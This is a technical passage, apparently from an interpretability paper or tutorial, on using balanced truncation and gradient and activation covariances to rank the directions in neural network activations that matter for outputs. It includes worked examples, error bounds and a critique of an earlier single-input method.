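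Using the residual stream at one token position as the state takes less computation. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) does this, treating depth as time and whatever attention writes into that position as an outside input. But attention computes its writes partly from the state itself. Dhor and Chen measured the strongest correlation between any direction of the state (after a nonlinear transformation) and any direction of the attention writes in three openly available language models. It was 0.82 in GPT-2 small, 0.96 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.95 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The state explained only 8% to 22% of the total variance in the writes, so the dependence is concentrated in a few directions. Even so, removing it before fitting a linear system moved the system's eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times the difference between fits to separate halves of the data. Dhor and Chen leave open whether the fit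 with or without the dependence is right.

A single position can also miss part of the computation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses a close relative of balanced truncation to find small subspaces that a task depends on. One task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In six language models, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final token was enough to produce the right name, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact because the information could reach the output by other routes. Removing subspaces at both the repeated name and the final token brought performance close to chance in all six models on the prompts used to find the subspaces. Removing a subspace at just one of these positions did so in only four. For the simpler task of making a verb agree with its subject, one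 direction at the final token was both sufficient and necessary. A single position is therefore a reasonable state for some behaviours, but this has to be tested for each behaviour.

The choice of layer also affects how many directions matter to the output. In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) examined a fully connected image classifier with ten classes and four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They counted the directions needed in each hidden layer to account for 99.99% of the output sensitivity. The first three layers needed 218, 218 and 215, and the last needed 10. Only a linear map separates the last hidden layer from the ten outputs, so at most ten directions there can affect them. Choosing an earlier layer leaves more of the network's processing to analyse, but the map from that layer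 to the output is more nonlinear.

Treating depth as time also suggests fitting one matrix $A$ to all layers, which works poorly. On GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen got a relative prediction error of 0.433 with a shared matrix and 0.263 with a separate one for each layer. Analysing one layer at a time avoids the assumption that all layers share a matrix.

### The input

"Input" can mean a small perturbation of one particular input, or it can mean the samples in a dataset. Suppose for a moment that the activation depends linearly on the network's input $u$, so $x = Bu$ plus a constant. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma_u$, the activations have covariance

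$$S = B\,\Sigma_u B^\top.$$

Perturbations of equal average size in every direction correspond to $\Sigma_u = I$, which gives $BB^\top$. The two meanings agree when the inputs are white noise and the map is linear.

Perturbations need only one input, and derivatives give their effects exactly in the limit of small changes. But perturbations give changes that never occur in real data the same weight as changes that do. Most small changes to an image's pixels look like static, and most small changes to a token's vector don't correspond to any token.

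Data samples fix this because they weight each direction by how much it varies in practice. The difference from white noise can be large. Dhor and Chen divided the total variance of the attention writes in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B-Base by the variance along their strongest direction and got 10.8, whereas white noise in the same 4,096 dimensions would give 4,096. Hamadouche and Hussain also use data samples, and note that these are not control signals in the classical sense. The drawback is that the ranking depends on the dataset, and a direction that matters only for rare inputs will score low.

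A researcher can also design the samples to isolate one fact. For the task with Mary and John, Schiffman wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and used the difference between each pair's activations. This subtraction cancels out variation in topic and wording, so the analysis finds directions that respond to the repeated name.

Data samples are the better default for predicting ablation results, which are also averaged over data. The single-input version is mainly useful because its results can be checked by hand.

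### The output

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary by applying a linear map, the unembedding, to its final hidden state. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Using all the logits as the output doesn't favour any particular behaviour. However, adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and most tokens have almost no chance of being chosen.

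Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, makes the difference precise. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the amount by which a change to the hidden state alters the gap between the logits of tokens $i$ and $j$. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Xu compares two quantities, which in this notation are

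$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

$D$ is the squared distance the logits move, ignoring any shift they all share. $F$ approximates small changes in the predicted probabilities. $D$ weights every pair of tokens equally, while $F$ gives almost all its weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely.

In ten language models, Xu changed the final state within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. Ranking directions by logit distance would put these near the bottom.

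A small case shows how the ranking depends on the output. Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", which could continue with "cup" or "glass". Suppose each has probability one half, and add two tokens with practically no chance, "anvil" and "comet". Let the state have three uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1:

- Direction $a$ raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowers that of "glass" by 0.5.
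- Direction $b$ raises "anvil" by 2 and lowers "comet" by 2.
- Direction $c$ raises "cup" and "glass" by 1 each.

PCA cannot rank them because their variances are equal. The table gives the squared sensitivity of four possible outputs to each direction.

| Output | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four logits | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | $b$ |
| Logit of "cup" | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | $c$ |
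| "Cup" logit minus "glass" logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | $a$ |
| Loss, if "cup" is correct | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | $a$ |

Each direction ranks first for at least one choice of output. Only $a$ affects which word the model is likely to choose, but it ranks last when the output is all the logits.

The loss is the negative log probability of the correct token. Using it doesn't require choosing tokens to compare, but its sensitivity depends on the probability the model gives the correct token. If the model gave "cup" a probability of 99%, the loss entry for $a$ would fall from 0.25 to 0.0001, while the logit difference entry would still be 1. At a single input, the loss can therefore give very small entries to directions that contribute to a correct answer when the model gives that answer a high probability.

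A logit difference avoids this, but the researcher has to name the behaviour in advance. For verb agreement, Schiffman adds the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracts those of "is" and "was". A single-number output also limits what balancing can find. If the network is linear after the chosen state, every input gives the same gradient and only one direction can have a nonzero score. Schiffman observed this in GPT-2 Large when the chosen state was the last one before the unembedding. The leading direction's squared singular value was $2.8\times10^{10}$ times the next one's, which was nonzero only because of rounding error. One layer earlier, where the map to the output is nonlinear, the ratio was about 2,500.

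The output can also be a later layer, which suits questions about how information moves through the network. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) takes a feature at a later layer and token position, and tests how well a linear map can predict it from earlier residual vectors. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the whole final residual vector as the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective number of directions that get through, out of 4,096 directions, is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all layers together. This count weights directions by their squared amplification, so it can miss weakly amplified directions like those Xu found to matter.

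The predicted probabilities are the most direct choice of output for ranking directions by their effect on predictions in general, but a logit difference is better for one specific behaviour.

### Moon's single-input version

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies the linear theory to small perturbations around a single input. The state is the activations of all hidden layers stacked into one long vector $x$, and the output $y$ is the network's whole output. The method runs the network on an input $u^*$ and computes two Jacobians, or matrices of derivatives, at that point:

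$$B = \frac{\partial x}{\partial u}, \qquad C = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}.$$

Each row of $B$ measures how quickly one neuron responds to changes in the input. The chain rule gives these rows as products of layer Jacobians, each a layer's weight matrix multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions. In $C$, Moon includes only direct effects on the output, so the columns for every hidden layer except the last are zero.

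The linearised network has no recurrence, which means $A=0$, and the two Lyapunov equations reduce to

$$P = BB^\top, \qquad Q = C^\top C.$$

Moon computes the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $PQ$, called modes, and the square roots $\sigma_i$ of its eigenvalues. These are the Hankel singular values of the linearised network, or its local values for short. Neuron $j$ then gets the score $\sum_i \sigma_i v_{i,j}^2$, which is high if the neuron has a large share in a strong mode. (A more general formula raises $\sigma_i$ to a power, but both examples use the first power.)

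The first example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output. At $u^*=0.5$,

$$B \approx (0.740,\ -0.238,\ 0.464,\ 0.073)^\top, \qquad C \approx (0,\ 0,\ 0.689,\ -0.438).$$

The only nonzero local value is 0.288. The neuron scores are 0.191 and 0.020 in the first layer, and 0.075 and 0.002 in the second. Moon concludes that the first neuron of the first layer dominates.

The second example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and two outputs. At the input $(0.3, -0.2)$ the local values are 0.198 and 0.003, so one mode carries nearly all of the local response. The scores are 0.124, 0.002 and 0.018 in the first layer, and 0.042, 0.009 and 0.006 in the second. Moon reports that the leading value falls to 0.060 at the input $(-2,-2)$, where the first-layer neurons are saturated, meaning that their activation functions are nearly flat and they hardly respond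 to changes in their input.

### The local values do not depend on the layer

A short derivation shows what the local values measure. For any matrices of matching size, $MN$ and $NM$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Moving $B$ from the front of the product to the back therefore gives

$$\lambda(PQ) = \lambda(BB^\top C^\top C) = \lambda(B^\top C^\top C B) = \lambda\big((CB)^\top(CB)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the nonzero eigenvalues. The local values are their square roots, so they are the singular values of $CB$.

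Now let the state be a single layer, with $C$ the full derivative of the output with respect to it. If every path from input to output crosses that layer, the chain rule says

$$CB = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial u}.$$

The right-hand side is the end-to-end Jacobian, which does not depend on the layer. The nonzero local values are therefore the same at every layer that meets the condition, and they can be computed without a Gramian. The residual stream of all tokens together meets the condition, but a single token's residual stream generally does not, and neither does the output of one MLP, because information can bypass them.

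Moon's stacked state gives the same values, since the zeros in $C$ remove every layer but the last from the product. The printed numbers confirm this:

$$0.464\times0.689 - 0.073\times0.438 = 0.288.$$

The first layer gives the same result. The full derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's two neurons, calculated backwards through the printed weights, are 0.270 and $-0.370$, and $0.740\times0.270 + 0.238\times0.370 = 0.288$.

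In the second network, multiplying the printed $C$ and $B$ reproduces the leading value of 0.198. At the saturated input $(-2,-2)$, recomputing the end-to-end Jacobian from the printed weights gives a leading value of about 0.033 rather than the reported 0.060, so the fall is about sixfold rather than threefold. The diagonal of $Q$ computed from the printed weights sums to about 0.64 at the first input and 0.71 at the saturated one, which contradicts Moon's report that the output becomes much less sensitive to the second layer. The leading value falls because the slopes of the first layer's activation functions drop from between 0.30 and 0.80 to between 0.04 and 0.12 in absolute value.

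The derivation also implies that there cannot be more local values than inputs or outputs, so a network with one output has at most one local value at each input point, however wide its layers are. The local values measure how strongly the network responds to small changes around one input point, so any information about a particular layer has to come from the directions.

### What the neuron scores leave out

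Moon's modes contain less information about the output than they seem to. With one input, $B$ is a single column, and

$$PQ\,B = B\,(B^\top C^\top C B) = \sigma^2 B.$$

So $B$ is the eigenvector, and the reported mode is $B$ divided by its length. In the first example, $B$ has length 0.908, and dividing by it gives $(0.815, -0.262, 0.511, 0.080)$, the mode Moon prints. The output affects the scores only through $\sigma$, which multiplies all of them equally, so the neurons are ranked only by how strongly they respond to the input.

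This method can produce a badly wrong ranking. In the first example, setting the entry in $C$ for the first neuron of the second layer to zero removes that neuron's effect on the output. But $B$ has not changed, so the method still ranks the neuron far above its neighbour, which is now the only neuron in the layer that affects the output.

With several inputs, the output has some influence on the modes because it determines which combination of the columns of $B$ comes first, but every mode is still a combination of those columns. In linear theory, Moon's modes are write directions. The method never computes the read directions and instead uses each mode to measure its own component, as $v_i^\top x$, which is correct only when the read and write directions are parallel.

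Stacking the layers causes a separate problem. The zeros in $C$ give the first layer no observability, even though the second layer receives all of its input from the first. Filling in the full derivatives for every layer would not fix the stacked version, because each layer carries the whole signal. A network with two hidden layers would count the signal twice and give $2\times0.288\approx0.575$ (doubled before rounding).

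### A corrected version

The repair is to analyse one layer at a time, with the full derivative of the output with respect to that layer, and to keep both vectors of each pair. Write the singular value decomposition of the end-to-end Jacobian as $CB = \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i f_i^\top$, where the $f_i$ are directions in the input and the $g_i$ directions in the output. The write and read directions at the chosen layer are then

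$$w_i = \frac{B f_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{C^\top g_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i}}.$$

The read directions $r_i$ and write directions $w_j$ satisfy the condition for balancing, since $r_i^\top w_j = g_i^\top CB f_j/\sqrt{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$ equals 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. If $J$ is the Jacobian from one layer to the next, multiplying $w_i$ by $J$ gives the next layer's write direction, and multiplying the next layer's read direction by $J^\top$ gives the current layer's read direction. The values $\sigma_i$ are the same at every layer.

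In the first example, this also gives a better neuron score, which is the neuron's response to the input multiplied by the output's full sensitivity to that neuron. This product is the part of the end-to-end derivative that passes through the neuron.

| Neuron | Response to input | Full output sensitivity | Product | Moon's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0.270 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
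| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | −0.370 | 0.088 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.320 | 0.075 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | −0.438 | −0.032 | 0.002 |

The products in each layer add up to 0.288. The second neuron of layer 1 carries about 31% of the signal, although Moon's score for it is only about a tenth of its neighbour's. The output is more sensitive to this neuron than to the first. The second neuron of layer 2 has a negative product because it offsets part of the other neurons' contribution.

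Within each layer, Moon's order happens to stay the same after the correction. It also stays the same in the second network if the products for the leading component are ranked by size. Comparing neurons across layers makes less sense because each layer passes on the same total.

Hamadouche and Hussain use a method close to this corrected version. They treat each layer separately and use the full derivatives of the logits, but they replace $BB^\top$ with the activation covariance and average $C^\top C$ over many inputs. Averaging breaks the identity with the end-to-end Jacobian, so the values can differ between layers.

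## Estimating the two matrices and computing the balanced directions

A ranking that is supposed to predict ablation results should average both of its matrices over data. The activation covariance $S$ takes the place of the controllability Gramian, and the gradient covariance takes the place of the observability Gramian:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top J\right].$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the output $y$ with respect to the layer's activation $x$, with one row per output and one column per entry of $x$. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along $v$. The balanced singular values $\sigma_i$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $SG$, just as the Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$.

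### Active subspaces and CoBRAS

Engineers used the gradient covariance before anyone balanced it against a covariance of states. In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) wanted to approximate simulations with around a hundred uncertain parameters, which have too many possible settings to explore. Their method averages the outer products of the output's gradients and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors span the active subspace, a term from Russi's 2010 PhD thesis. Each eigenvalue is the average squared derivative of the output along its eigenvector.

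Their small example is $f(x_1,x_2)=\exp(0.7x_1+0.3x_2)$. Every gradient of this function points along $(0.7, 0.3)$, and the function is constant along $(0.3,-0.7)$, so one gradient is enough to find the single combination of inputs that $f$ depends on. Scoring $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately would only show that $x_1$ matters more.

An active subspace does not account for how far the data move along each direction. This does little harm when every parameter has the same range, as Constantine and Gleich (2014) assume in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, but the variances in a layer of a network can be very unequal. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018) included the covariance and allowed several outputs in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model reduction for nonlinear systems by balanced truncation*,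 noticed that the resulting projection is the one balanced truncation gives when $S$ and $G$ replace the two Gramians. They named the method covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots (CoBRAS), where the adjoint snapshots are sampled gradients, and tested it on simulated systems that included a jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables.

An older approach uses no gradients. In *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2016) push each input and each state variable of a power-grid model away from its resting value by several amounts and record the responses. Its advantage is that it uses the real nonlinear response rather than a derivative. But in a layer with 4,096 entries, testing two signs and four sizes of push would take 32,768 runs around each activation of interest, whereas backpropagation computes a gradient in one backward pass.

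Recording activations and outputs is no substitute for computing gradients. Otto and colleagues consider a linear map of rank $r$ from $n$ activation entries. Identifying the $r$-dimensional subspace to which the output is sensitive requires at least $n-r$ recorded pairs of activations and outputs, whereas $r$ random gradients are almost always enough. For $n=4096$ and $r=10$, that is at least 4,086 pairs, compared with 10 gradients.

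### The procedure

1. Choose the layer, the token position, the output $y$ and a dataset.
2. Run the network on $s_x$ inputs and record the activations. Subtract their mean $\bar x$ and place the results side by side as columns:
$$X = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s_x}}\left[\,x_1-\bar x\ \ \cdots\ \ x_{s_x}-\bar x\,\right].$$
3. For each of $s_g$ inputs, draw a random vector $\xi$ with one entry per output, mean zero and identity covariance. Independent coin flips between $+1$ and $-1$ will do. Backpropagate the single number $\xi^\top y$ to the chosen layer, which gives $g = J^\top\xi$, and collect
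$$Y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s_g}}\left[\,g_1\ \ \cdots\ \ g_{s_g}\,\right].$$
4. Compute the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the estimated balanced singular values.
5. Keep the first $r$ columns of $U$ and $V$ and form
$$W_r = XV_r\Sigma_r^{-1/2}, \qquad R_r = YU_r\Sigma_r^{-1/2}.$$
The columns of $W_r$ are the write directions $w_i$, and the columns of $R_r$ are the read directions $r_i$.
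6. Measure each component as $z_i = r_i^\top(x-\bar x)$ and reconstruct the activation as $\hat x = \bar x + \sum_{i\le r} w_i z_i$.

This is Moore's algorithm with factors built from data. $XX^\top$ is the sample version of $S$, and $YY^\top$ estimates $G$ because $\xi$ averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}[gg^\top] = \mathbb{E}[J^\top\xi\xi^\top J] = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J] = G.$$

Multiplying out the formulas in step 5 confirms that $R_r^\top W_r$ is the identity, as balancing requires. It also gives

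$$w_i = \frac{S\,r_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{G\,w_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The component $z_i$ has variance $r_i^\top S r_i = \sigma_i$, so the first formula gives $w_i$ as the vector of slopes from a linear regression of the activation on $z_i$. These slopes describe how the whole activation tends to shift when $z_i$ rises by one unit.

### When there are many outputs

The random vector $\xi$ reduces the number of backward passes. An exact Jacobian takes one pass per output, which is practical for the ten-class image classifiers of Hamadouche and Hussain, who suggest random projections for larger outputs. For a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, using $\xi$ reduces the number of passes per input from 150,000 to one.

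It is better to use extra backward passes on new inputs than on repeated draws of $\xi$ for the same input, because new inputs average out the noise from both the choice of input and the choice of $\xi$, while repeated draws reduce only the noise from $\xi$. Each backward pass also goes through every layer above the chosen one, so the same passes can be used to analyze several layers.

If the output is the vector of predicted probabilities $p$, we can instead draw a token at random from $p$ and backpropagate the logarithm of its probability. The average outer product of these gradients with respect to the logits is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which is the weighting used in the quantity $F$ from Xu's comparison. Taking $2\sqrt{p_i}$ as the outputs and squared distance as the error gives the same $G$, so the error bound below applies to this version too.

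Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, estimated this kind of gradient matrix in GPT-2 small using random vectors, with one backward pass per vector. At the final layer, the estimate differed from a direct formula by 2.5% in Frobenius norm. Another useful check is to compare a few gradients with finite differences, as *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does before averaging $J^\top J$ over 8,000 events.

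### A two-dimensional example

Let a layer have two uncorrelated entries with mean zero, $h_1$ with variance 9 and $h_2$ with variance 1, and let the output be

$$y = 0.1\,h_1 + h_2.$$

The first principal component is $h_1$, which accounts for 90% of the activation variance. The output variance is $0.01\times9+1=1.09$, and $h_1$ contributes 0.09 of it, or 8%.

For balancing, $S$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the gradient is $(0.1, 1)$ at every input. $G$ therefore has rank one, and there is a single nonzero balanced singular value, with $\sigma_1^2=1.09$. The read direction is proportional to the gradient, $(0.1, 1)$. The write direction is proportional to $S$ times the read direction, which is $(0.9, 1)$. The angle between them is about 36 degrees, since

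$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.1\times0.9+1\times1}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{1.81}} \approx 0.806.$$

One pair reproduces the output exactly. If we measure $z = 0.1h_1+h_2$ and rebuild the activation as $z\,(0.9,1)/1.09$, the rebuilt activation's output is $z\,(0.09+1)/1.09 = z$, which is $y$.

Treating the write direction as an ordinary principal component gives a very different result. The orthogonal projection onto $(0.9, 1)$ depends only on $0.9h_1+h_2$, which is mostly $h_1$. The output becomes $0.542h_1+0.602h_2$, and the error, $-0.442h_1+0.398h_2$, has variance 1.92. Replacing the whole activation by its mean would give an error variance of only 1.09.

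| What the projection keeps | Error variance in $y$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing (both entries at their mean) | 1.09 |
| First principal component, $h_1$ | 1.00 |
| Second principal component, $h_2$ | 0.09 |
| Write direction, projected orthogonally | 1.92 |
| Read direction, projected orthogonally | 0 |
| Balanced pair, projected obliquely | 0 |

The orthogonal projection onto the read direction also succeeds, because the output is linear and the projection keeps the component of the activation that determines it. But it rebuilds the activation as about $(0.10, 0.99)\,y$, while activations with output $y$ average $(0.83, 0.92)\,y$. If the later layers were nonlinear, they would receive activations unlike those that normally produce that output.

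Hamadouche and Hussain make the mistake described in the fourth row when they turn their ranking into a projection. They orthonormalise a basis for the span of the write directions and use it both to measure and to reconstruct. This doesn't affect their counts of directions, which come from the singular values. Their main compression results use those counts only as layer widths for new networks, which they then train.

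*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) also finds that variance alone misranks directions in GPT-2. It defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. In the example, this product ranks the two directions correctly, with 0.09 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$. The product equals $\sigma_i^2$ for a direction that is an eigenvector of both $S$ and $G$. The example has no such direction, so scoring $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately does not find the combination that determines the whole output.

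### The error bound

Suppose the activation is Gaussian with covariance $S$, and the output is $y=f(x)$ for a function $f$ with continuous derivatives, with no other random input. A projection $P$ of rank $r$ keeps the part $Px$ and discards the rest. Given only $Px$, the prediction of the output with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional average

$$\hat f(Px) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid Px\right].$$

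The theorem that Otto and colleagues take over from Zahm and colleagues bounds the error of this prediction for every projection:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\hat f(Px)\|^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Tr}\left[G\,(I-P)\,S\,(I-P)^\top\right].$$

A second theorem finds the projection that makes the right-hand side smallest. It is the balanced oblique projection $P=W_rR_r^\top$, and the minimum is

$$\sigma_{r+1}^2+\sigma_{r+2}^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2.$$

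The mean squared output error is therefore at most the sum of the discarded squared values.

The first theorem rests on the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a function by its average squared slope. For a standard Gaussian $x$ and a function $h$ with a single output,

$$\mathrm{Var}(h(x)) \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla h(x)\|^2.$$

The inequality becomes an equality when the function is linear. With the kept part fixed, the discarded part still varies as a Gaussian, and the error is the variance of the output around its conditional average. The inequality bounds this variance by the squared gradient along the discarded directions, weighted by how much the activation varies along them. Averaging over the kept part and summing over the outputs gives the bound.

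The second theorem follows from matrix algebra. With $S=XX^\top$ and $G=YY^\top$, the right-hand side equals $\|Y^\top X - Y^\top PX\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The matrix $Y^\top PX$ has rank at most $r$. The closest such matrix to $Y^\top X$ is its truncated singular value decomposition, and the squared error is the sum of the squared discarded singular values. The balanced projection makes $Y^\top PX$ equal to this truncated decomposition.

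The same quantity is a reconstruction error, $\mathbb{E}\|G^{1/2}(I-P)(x-\bar x)\|^2$. PCA minimises this expression with the identity in place of $G$. Balancing is therefore PCA with reconstruction errors weighted by their effect on the output.

Unlike the guarantee for linear systems, this one allows a nonlinear $f$. It also concerns an average over inputs, as ablation experiments do. But it requires Gaussian activations, which real networks do not have. Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold for many other distributions. The constant can become very large if the data form separate clusters, because the output can differ between clusters even though its gradient is near zero inside each one.

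The condition about other random inputs fails when the state is a single token's residual stream, since the other tokens' vectors also affect the output. The bound then acquires a factor $C$. It must be large enough that $C$ times the overall variance of $x$ along every direction is at least the variance that remains when the other inputs are fixed. If everything is jointly Gaussian, $C=1$ is enough. But take a direction that varies only in one context out of ten, with variance 10 there, almost none elsewhere and the same mean throughout. Its overall variance is about 1, so $C$ has to be about 10. (Averaging $S$ and $G$ separately over such contexts can also distort the ranking itself.)

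### How close the bound is to the error

Zahm and colleagues show that for a linear function, the balanced projection's error equals the bound. They also show that for a quadratic function $\tfrac12x^\top Ax$ of independent standard Gaussian inputs, the projection that minimises the bound also minimises the error, and the bound is then twice the mean squared error.

The third case is a sum of sine waves, where minimising the bound can select the worst projection. One instance, with independent standard Gaussian inputs, is

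$$y = \sin(x_1) + 0.5\sin(4x_2).$$

Discarding $x_1$ gives a mean squared error of 0.43 and discarding $x_2$ gives 0.125, so $x_1$ matters more. But the squared balanced values are 0.57 for $x_1$ and 2.0 for $x_2$, so they rank $x_2$ first. This happens because the second wave is small but steep, and the gradient covariance increases with steepness.

With $r=0$, the bound implies that the output variance is at most the sum of all the squared values. The two are equal if the network is linear after the chosen layer, whatever the distribution of the activations. For the two sine waves, the sum is 2.57 and the output variance is 0.56, a ratio of 4.6. A ratio far from 1 means that the gradients are a poor guide to how much the output actually changes. A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence that they are a good guide, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the data are not Gaussian.

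PCA also has an error bound. If the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the activation moves, the mean squared error is at most $L^2$ times the sum of the discarded variances. Zahm and colleagues prove that the balanced bound is never larger than this, but add that a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

### Resampling costs exactly twice the error

The quantity in the theorem is the error of the best possible prediction. Resample ablation measures this error without computing the prediction itself, which nobody does for a large network. The method splits the activation $x$ into a kept part $a=Px$ and a discarded part $b=(I-P)x$. It then draws a replacement $b'$ from the distribution of $b$ given $a$, independently of the original $b$, and runs the later layers on $a+b'$. The original output is $y$, and the output with the replacement is $y'$.

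Once $a$ is fixed, $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, and the mean of that distribution is $\hat f(a)$. The squared distance between two such draws averages twice their variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|y-y'\|^2\mid a\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|y-\hat f(a)\|^2\mid a\right].$$

Averaging over $a$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-y'\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\hat f(Px)\|^2.$$

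This step does not require a Gaussian distribution or a linear network. Under the theorem's conditions, ablating every component after the first $r$ therefore changes the output by at most $2(\sigma_{r+1}^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2)$ on average. By the same argument, ablating only component $i$ changes the output by at most $2\sigma_i^2$ on average. If the later layers are linear, the average change equals the bound.

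The difficulty in practice is drawing $b'$ given $a$, because no two inputs have exactly the same kept part. The balanced projection helps here. Its kept and discarded parts are uncorrelated, and for Gaussian data uncorrelated parts are independent, so the discarded part of any other random input $\tilde x$ is a valid replacement:

$$x' = Px + (I-P)\tilde x.$$

In a real network, the two parts can depend on each other even when they are uncorrelated. Ordinary resampling then produces combinations that never occur in the network, and the factor of two is no longer exact. Drawing $\tilde x$ from inputs with a similar kept part reduces the problem but leaves fewer inputs to choose from.

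Mean ablation replaces $b$ with its average $\bar b$, so it predicts the output as $f(a+\bar b)$. Since $\hat f$ is the best prediction available from $a$, the error from mean ablation is at least the error in the theorem, and the two are equal in the linear case. The theorem's upper bound does not hold for mean ablation in general.

Dividing the mean squared error from resampling by twice the output variance gives a value from 0 to 1. For independent components, this value is the total Sobol' index, the share of output variance that involves the ablated components, alone or through interactions with others. Zahm and colleagues derive their connection to sensitivity analysis from the same identity between prediction error and unexplained variance. The indices of single components can sum to more than 1, because an interaction counts once for each component that takes part in it.

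### Centring

Otto and colleagues define their state covariance around the origin and let the user choose the origin, which might be an equilibrium of the physical system. A trained network has no such equilibrium, and its average activation can be far from zero. If the mean $\bar x$ is not subtracted, the matrix becomes $S+\bar x\bar x^\top$, and a direction can score highly because it has a large constant value.

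Suppose the output is equally sensitive to two uncorrelated directions. The first has mean 10 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0 and variance 4. The uncentred scores are $\sqrt{101}\approx10$ and 2, while the centred scores are 1 and 2. If the later layers are linear, mean ablation causes a mean squared output error of 1 for the first direction and 4 for the second, which matches the squares of the centred scores. The uncentred scores correspond to zero ablation, which also removes the mean. The theorem holds for either choice, but centring gives the smaller bound. Quemy centres the activations, as do Hamadouche and Hussain.

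The gradients don't need to be centred, and subtracting their mean can erase the information they carry. If the output is a single number and the later layers are linear, all the gradients are equal, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. "Gradient covariance" is therefore a loose name for this matrix, which is an average of outer products without the mean subtracted.

### How many samples

The matrix $Y^\top X$ has $s_g$ rows and $s_x$ columns, so the method cannot find more directions than there are gradient samples. Any zero values beyond that number result from the sample size and are not evidence about the network.

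Constantine and Gleich offer a rule of thumb for gradients. To examine the first $k$ eigenvalues in $n$ dimensions, take

$$s_g = \alpha\,k\ln n, \qquad 2\le\alpha\le10.$$

For 50 directions in a layer 4,096 wide, this gives between about 830 and 4,200 gradients. They derived it for a single output without the noise that $\xi$ adds, so the upper end is safer for a language model. Hamadouche and Hussain used 2,000 activations and 256 Jacobians for one classifier, and 10,000 activations and 512 Jacobians for a larger one. Each Jacobian contains ten gradients, so they used 2,560 gradients for the first classifier and 5,120 for the second.

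Weak directions need far more data to estimate than strong ones. In Constantine and Gleich's worst-case analysis, the number of samples that guarantees a given relative accuracy for the $k$-th eigenvalue grows with the square of $\lambda_1/\lambda_k$. An eigenvalue a hundred times smaller than the largest could therefore need 10,000 times as many samples as the largest. Otto and colleagues point out that the number of samples need not grow with the width of the layer if the effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest) is low. Dhor and Chen's figure of 10.8 for the attention writes in Qwen3-8B-Base is an effective rank in this sense. But the accuracy guaranteed in this case is relative to the largest eigenvalue, so estimates of the small ones may still be poor.

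Sampling noise also creates rankings where none exist. If Gaussian activations have variance 1 in all 4,096 directions and their covariance is estimated from 16,384 samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory predicts that the estimated eigenvalues will spread from about 0.25 to 2.25, although every true eigenvalue is 1. The decomposition of $Y^\top X$ can have the same problem because of sampling noise in both $Y$ and $X$.

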